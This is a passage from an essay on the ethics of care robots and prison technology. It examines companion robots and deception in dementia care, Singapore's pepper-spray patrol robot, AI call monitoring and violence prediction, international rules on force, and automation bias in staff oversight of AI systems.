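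But a carer chooses a white lie for one resident at one moment, sees how she reacts and can stop, whereas a manufacturer builds the same pretence into every robot it sells. White lies in care also usually spare a resident distress or get her to take her medicine, while the robot's pretence is meant to supply a relationship. The comparison is therefore a good defence of staff who go along with what a resident already believes, but a much weaker defence of a home that bought the robot hoping she would believe the pretence.

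### The argument from lost human contact

The Sparrows' second argument is that robots could do their jobs well and still leave older people lonelier, even if no one holds a false belief. Older people need human company, and those in care get much of it from staff who are there to do chores, such as the cleaner. Care providers are under constant pressure to cut costs, so when a machine takes over a chore, they are likely to save the wages instead of giving staff more time to talk with residents.

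*Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) supports the first step with medical research. In a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social life had shrunk between middle and old age had a higher risk of dementia. Another study followed 823 older people in Chicago, and the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Early dementia also makes people withdraw, which may explain part of the link. But the argument depends little on these studies, because loneliness is bad even when it doesn't lead to dementia.

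The step about costs is a prediction about managers, and it is the step most open to dispute. In the Japanese surveys, homes with more robots had slightly more staff, which counts against the prediction, but the surveys did not record how long anyone spent with residents. French professionals told Ware and colleagues that robots must never replace a human being. Yet one team used Paro only at night, when fewer staff are there, so that it would not disturb the daytime routine. After one of Hung and colleagues' projects, care home staff left residents unsupervised with Paro.

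Robots can also bring people together. A French activity leader set up a robot to sing and dance in a dementia unit. One very withdrawn woman slowly turned towards it and then reached for the activity leader's hand, which she had never done before. Because the activity leader was there with the robot, the story supports using robots with other people present, but it is little evidence about leaving residents alone with them.

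#### When the alternative is nobody

Defenders of robots object that critics compare robots with an ideal carer who has plenty of time. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman who told a British parliamentary inquiry that she had visited her husband in hospital and found him almost in tears after asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. When she told the nurse, the nurse replied that they would have changed the sheets. A machine that brought him a bottle would have done more for his dignity than the staff did. In south-west England, a social enterprise and a local branch of the charity Age UK have been testing AI companions with lonely older people, partly to help those waiting for a volunteer befriender, according to Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026).

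In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Robert Sparrow argues that older people need recognition, meaning that others acknowledge their worth, and that a machine cannot give it. Human carers often fail to give it too, but people widely regard that as a moral failing. If a machine becomes the normal response to an unstaffed shift, people may stop seeing the lack of staff as a failing. Budget decisions are also often the reason no carer is available, and it is easier to leave a waiting list long when an app makes the wait bearable.

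Both sides can be right about the same home. A lonely resident should not have to go without comfort to keep up the pressure for better staffing. But a manager who introduces a robot because nobody is available should make sure that residents don't end up with even less human company.

The Sparrows also imagine a facility where machines wash, feed, monitor and entertain everyone, and residents never need to talk to staff. No existing home is close to this. Coeckelbergh (2016), a philosopher of technology, partly defends such doom scenarios because they can stimulate the moral imagination. This one is a useful warning that small savings, each reasonable by itself, could together remove most human contact from a resident's day.

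### Loss of control and infantilisation

Sharkey and Sharkey worry that people will lose control over their care if robots serve the staff instead of them. Designers often aim to reduce carers' workload. If machines feed, lift and turn a woman at times that suit the staff, she has even less say than before and may come to feel like an object. Long before robots arrived, the psychologist Tom Kitwood described the danger that dementia care staff would treat a person as "a lump of dead matter".

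A robot carer does not necessarily harm a resident's dignity if she gives the orders. Sharkey and Sharkey imagine a robotic wheelchair that she could call to her bedside to take her to the toilet. The same motors and sensors could be used in a wheelchair that comes when she calls or in one that collects her at times set by the rota. Her control would need some limit, and they ask whether a robot should obey an old person who tells it to throw her off the balcony. But a home can give residents a great deal of control without coming close to that problem.

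Infantilisation means treating adults as children. The concern is that a robot shaped like a baby seal could encourage baby talk and make the resident, and anyone watching, see her as a child again. Most residents in Hung and colleagues' studies did not report feeling infantilised, but two women who met the robot Lovot told the researchers that such robots were for other people, who were "more needy" or less capable.

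The French professionals disagreed about the cause. A psychologist and a physical therapist blamed the design. They said that Paro, the robot seal, looked like "a big cuddly toy", while residents preferred Nao and did not think of it as something for children. Another psychologist blamed staff who say things like "you've got a nice toy". A home can correct how its staff talk straight away, but it cannot change how Paro looks.

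The embarrassed son saw a loss of comportment dignity in his mother, but her dignity in the sense of self-respect seems to have been intact, and she was enjoying herself with other people. Since it was her dignity, her view should normally prevail. The exception is a resident who plays with the robot because there is nothing else to do. Nussbaum warns that people in restricted circumstances learn to want only what they think they can get, so a resident's contentment is better evidence if she could have gone to the garden or a card game instead.

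### What carers lose

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that carers learn things by looking after a dependent person that are hard to learn elsewhere, above all empathy and reciprocity, the understanding that everyone needs help at some times and owes it at others. Because people learn these through practice, carers who hand the work over to machines lose something valuable in their own lives. They may also be worse at caring when a machine is no use. Sparrow finds her argument somewhat plausible.

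One reply is that exhausted carers don't learn much empathy either, and Vallor accepted that machines can help carers by taking on part of the burden. Amanda Sharkey adds that carers need the ten capabilities too. Much of their work is poorly paid and undervalued, and women do most of it. The caring practice Vallor describes stays largely intact if a machine lifts a resident while the carer talks to them, but not if the machine lets the carer leave the room.

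A French psychologist described a case that is harder to classify. She was sad at first to see patients confide in a robot. Later she came to think that some of them were telling it things they wanted her to hear but could not say to her directly. She was in the room during these conversations and was still learning about the patients.

### Three hard cases

#### A resident grieves for a robot she thought was alive

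Suppose a woman with dementia spends every afternoon for three months with a robotic cat that she believes is real. When the loan ends, the supplier collects the cat, and she cries and searches for it under the bed. Her grief does not make her life less dignified, since Nussbaum's list of the capabilities a dignified life requires includes being able to love and to grieve. Other people wronged her earlier, when they encouraged an attachment that they controlled and knew they would end.

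A geriatrician told Ware and colleagues that taking the robot away could cause intense anxiety, crises or crying episodes, particularly in people with psychotic disorders. A home should therefore decide before the first session whether the robot can stay, who will pay for repairs, and which residents should not start using it. If the robot cannot stay, staff can at least plan how its use will end. One doctor who uses a robot to distract patients during painful bandage changes tells them what it is for and leaves it with them for a while afterwards before moving on to something else.

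If the robot cat is gone, a soft toy might help. In the Australian trial, a switched-off Paro did as well as a working one on pleasure and agitation, although those residents were not mourning a lost robot. Staff can comfort the resident without discussing whether the cat was alive. Insisting that it was only a machine would probably add confusion to her grief. If she asks directly, however, she is no longer playing along with a pretence and should get a truthful answer in words she can follow.

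Companion robots, which some American states subsidise for older people through public health programmes, can collect years of confidences. Sweatman (2026) reported in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* that Clara Xie, a doctoral student in computer science, is asking older people in Canada what should happen to such a robot and its data when its owner dies. A daughter might treasure her mother's last conversations with the robot, though her mother may have told it things because her daughter wasn't there to hear them.

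#### A resident refuses the carer but accepts the machine

Sharkey and Sharkey thought that some frail people might prefer a machine for bathing or using the toilet. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (2021) offers an explanation based on social dignity, which is the dignity a person perceives herself to have and which changes with how other people treat her. A machine cannot look at her with pity or disgust, so she may feel less exposed with it than with a human carer. On this view, the advantage is the lack of human contact, which the Sparrows object to. The advantage is lost if somebody is watching through a camera on the machine.

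Robert Sparrow accepts that people's choice of a robot counts in favour of using one, but he warns against giving that choice too much weight, because designers and managers decide which options people have. For example, a woman may prefer a machine because the only carer on shift is rough and in a hurry. Staff should first find out why she refuses the carer. She may want a female carer, someone who speaks her language, or half an hour for her painkiller to work. If she still prefers the machine after staff have offered her these, overriding her would harm the self-respect that human care is supposed to protect.

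Her choice has a practical drawback. A carer who washes a resident may notice a bruise or an early pressure ulcer, so the home would have to agree with her on another way to check her skin. Suitable machines are also scarce. Japanese companies have developed an automatic bathtub and a robot that helps people feed themselves, but according to Robohub's article, current companion systems cannot wash or dress anyone. In most homes, respecting her wish would mean a toilet that washes and dries, plus a carer who waits outside the door.

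#### A talking robot claims to care

Paro never tells a person that it loves her, but a robot with a language model can say so in a warm voice, use her name and ask about her knee. Sorell and Draper's test does not cover this case, because she may know that she is talking to a machine and still believe what it tells her about its feelings. The reply that she is only playing along is also weaker when the machine keeps supplying one side of the story.

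There are good reasons not to let a robot claim to care about a resident. Caring about someone involves noticing how they are and continuing to be there. Robohub's article cites a review which found that software for reading emotions from faces performed worst on older faces, so the robot may not notice that a resident is upset. The manufacturer can also change the robot's manner with an update or end the service. A designer could have the robot say that it is a machine, that it enjoys nothing, and that it can keep the resident company until her son arrives. Some residents would find that less comforting, but fewer would be misled about whom they can rely on.

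A French care home has gone much further. Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026), a news agency report, describes Livana, a telephone with a conversational AI that seven of the home's 29 residents with Alzheimer's disease are trying out. A care assistant hands the receiver to one of them, 83-year-old Mme R., who hears an AI speaking as her grandson Bastien. She says proudly that she has paid her taxes, a statement she repeats many times a day. After about ten minutes she tires of the conversation and gives the receiver back.

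The case for Livana is serious. A resident's family and the home's psychologist set it up with happy memories from the resident's life, and the company keeps no audio. The home uses it to calm very agitated residents without drugs, and the director says it will never replace professionals. But it also keeps residents occupied when the home is short of staff, the situation that worried the Sparrows.

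If Mme R. believes she is talking to Bastien, she is being deceived, even by Sorell and Draper's high standard for deception. This is also worse than an ordinary white lie, because she is giving her news and affection to a grandson who never receives them. The family could keep most of the benefit by using the same memories with a voice that belongs to nobody she knows. If they want to keep his voice, they should at least consider whether she would have agreed when she was well, and Bastien should keep ringing her himself.

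### What residents think

Most contributors to this debate have been philosophers, engineers and care professionals. Bradwell, Jones and colleagues noted that little research had directly tested how common worries about deceit, infantilisation and lost contact are among the people concerned. The best evidence probably comes from Hung and colleagues' interviews with and observations of 46 residents, most of whom welcomed the robots. Staff or researchers were always present, so the study does not show how residents would feel if left alone with a robot. People with advanced dementia can also show enjoyment but be unable to say whether they feel patronised.

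Evidence of residents' views in France comes partly from staff. Ware and colleagues interviewed available professionals who had used robots, which probably leaves out many staff who wanted nothing to do with robots. Even so, the interviewees described residents who walked out, including one who asked, "do you take me for a fool?" Some later came back to see what the group was doing.

Several residents thought the robots were a good idea for somebody else. At the Broca hospital in Paris, a humanoid robot called Miroki asked Michèle, a 72-year-old resident in a wheelchair, how it could be useful. She suggested reading to people who can't read for themselves. The two Canadian women similarly thought Lovot was for needier residents. This may be generosity or a polite refusal. Either way, a manager may get a more favourable answer by asking residents whether the home should have a robot than by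 asking each of them whether they want it themselves.

Two Cardiff University researchers write in a Robohub article that older people can see value in companion robots, but that acceptance depends partly on whether they feel in control. The wheelchair example meets that condition better than a telephone that a care assistant hands over when someone is agitated.

The Sparrows proposed that older people should deliberate together about whether they want such robots. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that replacing real company with a machine is unethical in any case, since residents might discuss it thoroughly and vote for the machine. The residents' decision should count heavily, at least on the question of lost contact, because they are the people who would lose it. A home could ask them fairly by showing them the robot, telling them what it costs, and offering as an alternative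 the hours of a carer's time that the same money would buy.

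## What may a robot do in a prison?

Care home residents can at least discuss whether they want a robot, but prisoners usually get no say. Instead of getting consent, prison officials have to show that each thing a robot does is legal, necessary and proportionate. Carrying a camera around a yard is fairly easy to justify, searching a cell is harder, and pepper-spraying somebody is harder still. The Singapore Prison Service planned to put a robot that carries pepper spray into its exercise yards from October 2026.

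### PROTECT in the yard

The Singapore robot is called PROTECT, short for Prisons Robot To Eradicate Conflicts and Threats. The prison service developed it with HTX, a government agency that supplies technology to Singapore's police, prisons and rescue services. It weighs half a tonne and is 157 cm tall. The plan was to place one in each of three institutions, which the service declined to name, for a three-month trial.

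The PROTECT robot patrols set routes on its own, according to a press release from the Singapore Prison Service (2026). It streams live video and sound to a control centre, where an officer can take over the controls and speak to prisoners through it. If prisoners disobey a lawful instruction, the officer can trigger a loud sound, a light meant to distract them, or an irritant spray. Officers must follow "established rules of engagement", but the press release does not include these rules.

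The spray reaches about 5 metres. Mujibah reported that the robot would use it on prisoners who do not comply "for about 20 seconds, before officers get to the scene". The 20 seconds could be how long the robot sprays or how long officers take to arrive. Officers with hand-held cans normally spray in bursts of a second or two, so a continuous 20-second jet would be far more force than they normally use.

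*Robot trials in prison*, a broadcast report (Khattar, 2026), presented the robot PROTECT as the "first responder" when a yard gets rowdy. PROTECT cannot yet detect incidents, so someone else has to notice the fight. The prison service already uses video analytics to detect fights, so it could later let software raise the alarm and send the robot, leaving an officer to decide only whether to spray. An officer who joined at that point would not have seen how the fight began.

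Ridley Lim, who works on future operations at the prison service, said officers might want the help because they have to watch for threats during yard sessions while also answering prisoners' questions and requests, according to *三台监狱巡逻监管机器人下月起试用 可远程喷刺激性喷雾应对冲突* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. PROTECT would assist during these sessions but not patrol around the clock. The service planned to assess the trial before deciding on wider use.

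The robot comes as assaults in Singapore's prisons are rising, from 54.4 per 10,000 inmates in 2024 to 76.7 in 2025, an increase of 41%. The prison service attributes this to more young offenders and remand prisoners, who it says are more impulsive and have more trouble adjusting. If that is right, extra staff for new arrivals might help as much as a robot would. The rate is still modest by international standards. In 2022 a prison service director called Singapore's rate low compared with 120 and 600 per 10,000 overseas, according to Mothership's *This is what happens when inmates turn violent in S'pore prison* (2022).

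Three months is probably too short to show whether PROTECT reduces assaults. If each of the three institutions held 1,000 prisoners, the 2025 rate would mean about 23 assaults a year in total, or about six during the trial, some of them in cells or workshops. A fall from six to three could easily be due to chance. The trial can still show how quickly the robot reaches a fight, whether it gets stuck and how often officers use the spray. In early December 2026, the three months were not yet over and no results had appeared.

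PROTECT also seems to have attracted little published criticism, unlike Xavier, an earlier HTX robot. In 2021 the agency had two Xavier robots patrol a housing estate and a shopping centre for three weeks. The digital rights activist Lee Yi Ting objected that such devices add to people's sense that they must watch what they say, according to CBS News' *Singapore trials patrol robots to warn people of "undesirable" behavior*. Prisoners are used to cameras, but a robot that streams sound from the yard can also pick up conversations that no officer is close enough to hear.

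### Fifteen years of robot guards

In 2011 South Korea's justice ministry planned a month-long trial of robot guards at a jail in Pohang, as part of an $864,000 project, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korean robot prison guards* (2011). The robots would roll along the corridors at night and scan the cells for suspicious activity or injured prisoners. Yirka (2012) reported in *Robot guards being tested in South Korea* that the tests had begun by April 2012. The robots carried several cameras, a microphone and a speaker, and moved by themselves within set areas. If they found trouble, they alerted human guards, who decided what to do.

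It is unclear how that trial ended, but the robots do not appear to have stayed in use. The South Korean Ministry of Justice's *제2차 형의 집행 및 수용자의 처우에 관한 기본계획* (2026), a five-year plan for the country's prisons, leaves them out of its timeline of prison technology since 2002. The ministry admits that it halted or postponed most of the futuristic projects in its previous plan, and blames high costs and the lack of a specialist department for its slow adoption of AI. Korean prisons held an average of 63,680 people in 2025 in space meant for 50,614, so the ministry still needed help and would probably have bought more robot guards if the first ones had been useful.

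Singapore's prison service had also tested a robot before PROTECT. In a news report from the COVID-19 period, republished by the security trade fair Milipol Asia-Pacific, a commander of the prisons' tactical unit, SPEAR, described testing a robot that could send back video, spray irritants and emit distracting light and sound. He wanted it for lockdowns in which prisoners behind a grille had produced a lot of "biowaste" and sending a person in might be undesirable. This use is narrower than deploying a robot in a yard full of people, and in some ways easier to justify, because a barrier separates the prisoners from everyone else.

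*Israel unveils rail-mounted robot to guard borders, bases, and prisons* (Benson, 2025) describes trials at Ela Prison in Beersheba, Israel, of a robot that runs along a fixed rail and draws its power from it. The robot can detect and track people and vehicles, and has unspecified tools for responding remotely to incidents. The trials took place on the prison walls, according to *Successful pilot on the prison wall* (Haredim 10, 2025). Because the robot cannot leave its rail, it cannot run anyone over in the yard or move closer to a fight. Officials called the trials successful but gave no figures, and the threats were simulated.

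Global Tel*Link, an American company that sells telephone services to prisons, filed a patent for a robot that could patrol, check identities by fingerprint or iris, and take orders for the prison shop. It could also use an electroshock weapon, rubber projectiles, gas or physical contact, "autonomously" or under remote control. EFF, an American digital rights group, warned that the software might mistake a hug, a fist bump or a man holding a broom for a threat. EFF acknowledges that companies patent many things they never build, and Global Tel*Link would not tell the group whether it had dropped the idea. The patent is evidence that a supplier has considered automated force, but it does not show that any prison has bought such a robot.

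Singapore may next use humanoid robots in its prisons. On 30 September 2026 the government opened a centre to develop them, run by HTX and backed by about $100 million. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, reported that prison officers would be among those working with the robots. Possible tasks include searching cells and checking yards, and the centre has built a mock cell for the robots to practise in. Edwin Tong, a government minister, said the robots would take on routine or dangerous work while officers concentrated on work that needs empathy and judgement. A cell search can also need empathy and judgement, for instance when an officer finds a razor blade and has to work out whether the prisoner meant to hurt himself or somebody else.

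### Patrol robots outside prisons

Shopping centres, car parks and stations have used patrol robots for longer than prisons have, so their experience helps test the makers' promises. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* reports that the non-profit newsroom Proof News found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Most of the cancelled contracts were with Knightscope, the largest American supplier.

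The city of Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year pilot after less than ten months because its park robot had not identified any crimes or led to any arrests. San Antonio airport tested a robot for a month, but it had trouble finding its way and responded poorly to door alarms. In Salem, Oregon, complaints about a car park fell sharply after a robot pilot ended. A police sergeant there could not tell whether the robots had had a lasting effect or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop. The before-and-after studies of Oxevision have the same uncertainty about cause.

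Customers who could see the robots at work often chose not to keep them, though a cancelled contract does not prove that a robot failed. Salem cited a lack of money, and New York gave Proof News no reason for dropping its robot at Times Square station. A park robot that records no crime may have deterred some, although there is no good evidence that it did. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, called these robots "security theater", meaning that they show the public somebody is doing something.

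Some of these problems would be smaller in a prison yard, which has a fence, a known layout and officers close by, but the risk of collision would remain. In 2016 a Knightscope robot in a shopping centre veered to avoid a 16-month-old boy, but he ran backwards into it and it ran over his foot. Prisoners in a fight also move suddenly and unpredictably, and PROTECT weighs as much as six or seven men.

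These patrol robots did not use weapons on anybody, so their record is no guide to the effects of PROTECT's spray. Human officers' use of spray is better evidence. In 2017 and 2018 the prison service for England and Wales gave staff at four prisons a hand-held irritant spray called PAVA, and its own evaluation found no effect on the overall level of violence. The spray may have stopped individual fights without deterring others. If PROTECT works the same way, it could be useful in an emergency without changing Singapore's assault rate.

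### Software that listens and predicts

Many more prisoners are likely to encounter AI software than a robot. The Marshall Project reported that large American prison telephone companies now include AI call monitoring in their standard service. Ohio lawmakers set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every prisoner's calls. Prisons can also start using this software for new purposes. During the pandemic, at least three states used Verus, LeoTech's call-monitoring software, to search for mentions of coronavirus. Tracking an outbreak may well have been worthwhile, but it is different from catching someone arranging a drug delivery.

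No public data seem to exist on how often Verus misses a threat or flags an innocent remark. The software may transcribe words wrongly. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from five companies, including Amazon, whose transcription service Verus uses. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The technology has improved since then, but a prison should test it on its own noisy telephone lines before relying on it. The software may also transcribe a remark correctly but miss its meaning, as when a man says he will kill his brother for forgetting their mother's birthday.

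An officer who has time to listen to the recording of a flagged call can correct many false alarms. Missed threats are harder to discover because nobody has a reason to replay a call that the software did not flag. A prison could estimate how many threats are missed by having staff listen to a random sample of unflagged calls, but that would intrude further on the privacy of those prisoners and their families.

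Another problem with predicting violence is that most prisoners will not assault anyone in a given year. Suppose a program flags 80% of the prisoners who will commit an assault and 10% of those who won't. The table shows the results for two prisons with 10,000 inmates each, one with Singapore's 2025 assault rate and one with the higher of the two overseas rates, assuming that a different prisoner commits each assault.

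| | 77 future attackers | 600 future attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 62 | 480 |
| Wrongly flagged | 992 | 940 |
| Missed | 15 | 120 |
| Share of flagged prisoners who will attack someone | 6% | 34% |

In the calmer prison, about 94 of every 100 flagged prisoners would have hurt nobody. The news organisation ProPublica found a similar problem with a real risk score that a Florida county used for people under arrest. Only 20% of those marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. That tool predates modern AI, and newer programs can use much more data, but the extra data helps little if it mainly records which prisoners officers watched and reported most.

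The British "AI violence predictor" and a Korean model for predicting problem behaviour, planned for 2026 to 2028, both draw on prisoners' past incidents. Neither The Marshall Project's report nor the Korean plan gives an accuracy figure. An overall figure would be close to useless, because in the calmer prison in the table, a program that never flagged anybody would be right about more than 99% of prisoners. The ministries should publish how many people the software flags, how many of them later become violent, how many attackers it misses, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some ethnic groups.

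The harm from a false alarm depends on what staff do next. If a high score leads an officer to ask a prisoner how he is getting on with his cellmate, a mistake wastes ten minutes. If it leads to a transfer or less time in the yard, the prison has restricted his life because of something he has not done. He may find it hard to disprove a score when nobody has told him what went into it.

### What the rules allow

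The main international standard is the Nelson Mandela Rules, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2015 as minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners. They are not a treaty, but courts and inspectors often refer to them. Under Rule 82, prison staff may use force only in self-defence, to stop an attempted escape, or against active or passive physical resistance to a lawful order. Staff must use no more force than is strictly necessary and report the incident to the prison director immediately.

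The grounds for using force under Rule 82 apply differently when an officer controls a robot remotely. An officer in a control room is in no physical danger, so she cannot justify pepper-spraying a prisoner as self-defence, even if he is hitting the robot with a chair. If prisoners are fighting each other, she would have to justify spraying them by their resistance to her order to stop. Passive resistance, such as refusing to stand up, can also justify some force, but it would rarely make pepper spray strictly necessary, because staff have time to talk to a man who stays sitting down.

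European case law on spray is stricter still. In *Tali v. Estonia* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held that the circumstances did not justify officers' use of pepper spray on a prisoner. It noted that the spray can have serious effects in a confined space and that the officers had helmets and shields they could have used instead. The judgment does not bind Singapore, but under its reasoning a robot's use of spray would be easier to justify in an open yard than in a corridor or a cell, and officers would also have to consider what other equipment they had.

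The Mandela Rules also affect less dramatic uses, such as call monitoring and cell searches. Prisoners must be able to consult a lawyer in full confidentiality, so call-monitoring software must reliably exclude those calls, not just delete the recordings afterwards. Searches must respect privacy and be necessary and proportionate, and prisoners may keep papers about their court cases without giving the prison access to them. A humanoid robot that searched a cell with its cameras on would film those papers unless officers prevented it, for example by letting the prisoner seal them first or by checking the bundle themselves in front of him without reading it.

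In October 2024 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that includes the United Kingdom, adopted a recommendation on AI in prisons and probation. It is not legally binding, and it does not apply to Singapore, South Korea, Israel or the United States. Under it, governments should use AI for safety and good order only where strictly necessary and proportionate. The technology should assist staff without replacing them, human contact should remain central, and people should be able to have a human review decisions that affect their rights. The British violence predictor would be much easier to reconcile with these principles if officers used it to decide whom to help than if a score automatically moved a prisoner to a stricter regime.

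PROTECT would meet part of the European standard, because an officer decides on every use of force. The claim that it frees officers to spend time with prisoners is harder to assess, because that depends on how managers staff the shifts. Contact between officers and prisoners may improve if a robot in the yard allows one officer to talk to prisoners while another watches the screens, but it will get worse if the prison sends one officer fewer into the yard.

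### One decision to spray

Suppose 40 prisoners are in a yard. An officer watching PROTECT's video sees one man kneeling on another and punching him, while a third pulls at the attacker's arm. Her colleagues on foot are 20 seconds away.

She first has to work out what is happening. PROTECT has a nearly all-round view but is shorter than most men, so a ring of onlookers could hide the fight from its cameras. Fixed cameras higher up may show her more, if she has time to check them as well as her other screens. The third man might be a rescuer or a second attacker. If she cannot tell, she has a good reason not to aim at him.

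Next she orders the men to stop and move apart. This is a fair warning only if they can hear, understand and obey it. The man on the ground cannot move away, and another may be deaf, psychotic or unable to understand her language. Loud noise and a dazzling light might break up the fight, but they would also make her instructions harder to follow. She therefore has to pause after the warning and watch for partial compliance, such as an attacker who stops punching but is too frightened to let go.

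Whether the spray is necessary then depends on what it would achieve before her colleagues arrive. If two men are only shoving each other, she can keep talking and wait. If one of them has a blade, somebody could die within 20 seconds, and spraying may be the least harmful thing she can do. The punches in this example fall between those two cases, and she would have to judge how badly the man underneath is hurt.

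The prison may also have a milder irritant. During the pandemic, SPEAR officers found a mixture based on lemongrass and menthol that caused less coughing and mucus. Mothership reported that a commander considered it less effective than ordinary pepper spray, but the report republished by Milipol Asia-Pacific described it as equally effective. If it can stop a fist fight, an officer who may use no more force than necessary should choose it over ordinary pepper spray.

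Proportionality also covers everyone else the spray might hit. Fighting men are within arm's reach of each other, so a jet aimed at the attacker will probably also hit his victim and the man trying to help. Wind can carry the spray to onlookers, one of whom may have asthma. The operator could drive closer and use a shorter burst, but that would bring a half-tonne robot up to men lying on the ground. At the press demonstration, PROTECT drove through a plastic chair before it stopped. Driving it into a crowd should count as a use of force in itself.

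After the first burst, the men can hardly see. One who stumbles towards the robot or fails to lie down may be blinded and in pain, so the officer needs a separate justification for a second burst. PROTECT cannot rinse his eyes or turn him on his side if he passes out. Staff have to bring water, move him into clean air and check his breathing, and a nurse or doctor should examine everyone the spray has hit, including the victim. The officer should send for this help before she sprays. If nobody can come for ten minutes, the spray could leave several men struggling to breathe, monitored only by camera, and only a very serious threat would justify it.

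Afterwards she reports the incident to the prison director, as the Mandela Rules require, and the prison keeps the recordings. These should include the minutes before the fight as well as the spraying, so that a reviewer can see whether there was still time for a milder response.

### Anger and distance

A robot could make prison staff less violent. Officers who run into a fight are frightened, and some are angry, especially if a prisoner has just hit a colleague. They may strike in self-defence or keep hitting after the danger has passed. An officer operating a robot from a control room is in no danger, so she can take a few seconds to think and ask a supervisor. If a prisoner attacks the robot, no officer is hurt, so staff have no reason to retaliate. The robot also records what the officer does.

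This benefit would be greatest in prisons where staff often injure people, provided that the robot takes the place of officers with batons. The Singapore Prison Service instead argues that PROTECT will make officers safer, because they can respond faster and will have less need to enter the scene immediately. Protecting officers is a legitimate aim, but this argument does not show that prisoners will suffer less force.

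The opposite worry is that distance makes force easier. An officer who has to walk into a fight risks getting hurt, so she has a strong reason to try talking first. If she can press a button in another room, she takes no such risk, and she does not smell the spray or hear the coughing. The psychologist Stanley Milgram found a similar effect in his obedience experiments in the 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. When the victim was in another room, 65% of volunteers went up to the strongest shock. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when they had to press his hand onto a metal plate. Milgram's volunteers were hurting an innocent man, while an officer may be rescuing somebody, so the percentages do not carry over to a prison, but there is little reason to think that officers are immune to the effect.

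Officers who control a robot remotely may also come to know less about the prisoners. An officer who works in the yard may know that two men are cousins who always argue after a family visit, and that calling one of them over by name will end the argument. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a security firm in Ohio, told 404 Media that calming such situations takes a human touch, and that "a robot can't do that", though she has an interest in the matter because she sells the services of human guards. An officer can talk to prisoners through PROTECT, which might work quite well if the officer knows them, but probably would not if they hear a stranger's voice from a machine with a spray nozzle.

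Both effects could occur in the same prison, so officers might punch prisoners less but spray them more. A simple count of staff assaults on prisoners could then look like an improvement, even though spray was hurting more prisoners. The prison service could check for this by recording every fight in yards with and without a robot, how staff ended it, and who needed treatment. If officers with a robot spray people in the kind of fight that their colleagues elsewhere stop by talking, distance has made it easier for them to use force.

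## Can staff supervise these systems well enough to catch their failures?

Human oversight means that named staff can understand a system, notice its errors, and override or stop it in time. Suppliers and managers often answer worries about these machines by saying that a member of staff remains in charge, but this is reassuring only if staff can exercise that oversight. An officer who operates PROTECT, the Singapore prison robot, has to control one machine while watching a fight, whereas a night carer may have to supervise 20 bedroom sensors, two lifting machines and a delivery robot while doing her main job of looking after the residents.

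### Four steps on a night shift

To catch a failure, staff have to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and act before somebody is hurt. At three in the morning, a care home might have two carers on duty, each responsible for 20 residents. If the sensor in one bedroom stops working while one of them is changing a resident's wet sheets in another, they may not notice.

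A carer on a night shift may not notice that a sensor has failed, because a dead sensor looks much like a quiet room on many screens and her tablet may be in her pocket. If she does see a message that there is no reading, she has to work out whether the resident has gone to the bathroom, pulled up a blanket or stopped breathing, or whether the software has crashed. An agency carer on her first night in the building might never have seen the message.

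A care worker who gets an alert while changing a resident's bed has to decide whether to leave the woman half-dressed on a bare mattress. If the last nine alerts like it were false alarms, she will probably finish the bed first. Responding is also hard because the room that triggered the alert is at the far end of the corridor and her colleague is busy with a resident who needs two people to lift him.

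Oversight fails if any step fails. If each of the four steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all four would succeed about 66% of the time. A clearer screen would help with the first two steps, and training would help with the second and third. The fourth depends mostly on how many staff are on shift.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its lack of alerts, over one's own checks. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which she fails to act because the machine did not prompt her. In night monitoring, the main risk is omission errors, such as skipping a visit because no alert has sounded. Most experiments test commission errors, which are easier to set up because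 researchers can plant wrong advice.

People's accuracy can drop sharply when an AI system gives them a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

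The study closest to ward work is *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). Participants, mostly nursing students, rated from 1 to 10 how concerned they were about intensive care patients, some of whom were heading for an emergency. According to AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, they told emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that they could not tell them apart at all, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the safer patients.

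Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%, and then saw the AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often wrong advice misled the experts. Even so, asking people to make their own judgement first may give them some protection. On a ward, a nurse could look at the patient and record what she sees before opening the software's reading.

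#### Explanations and training

The evidence that staff catch more errors when software explains itself is poor. Explanatory annotations made no significant difference in the nursing study. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of explanation or none. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy.

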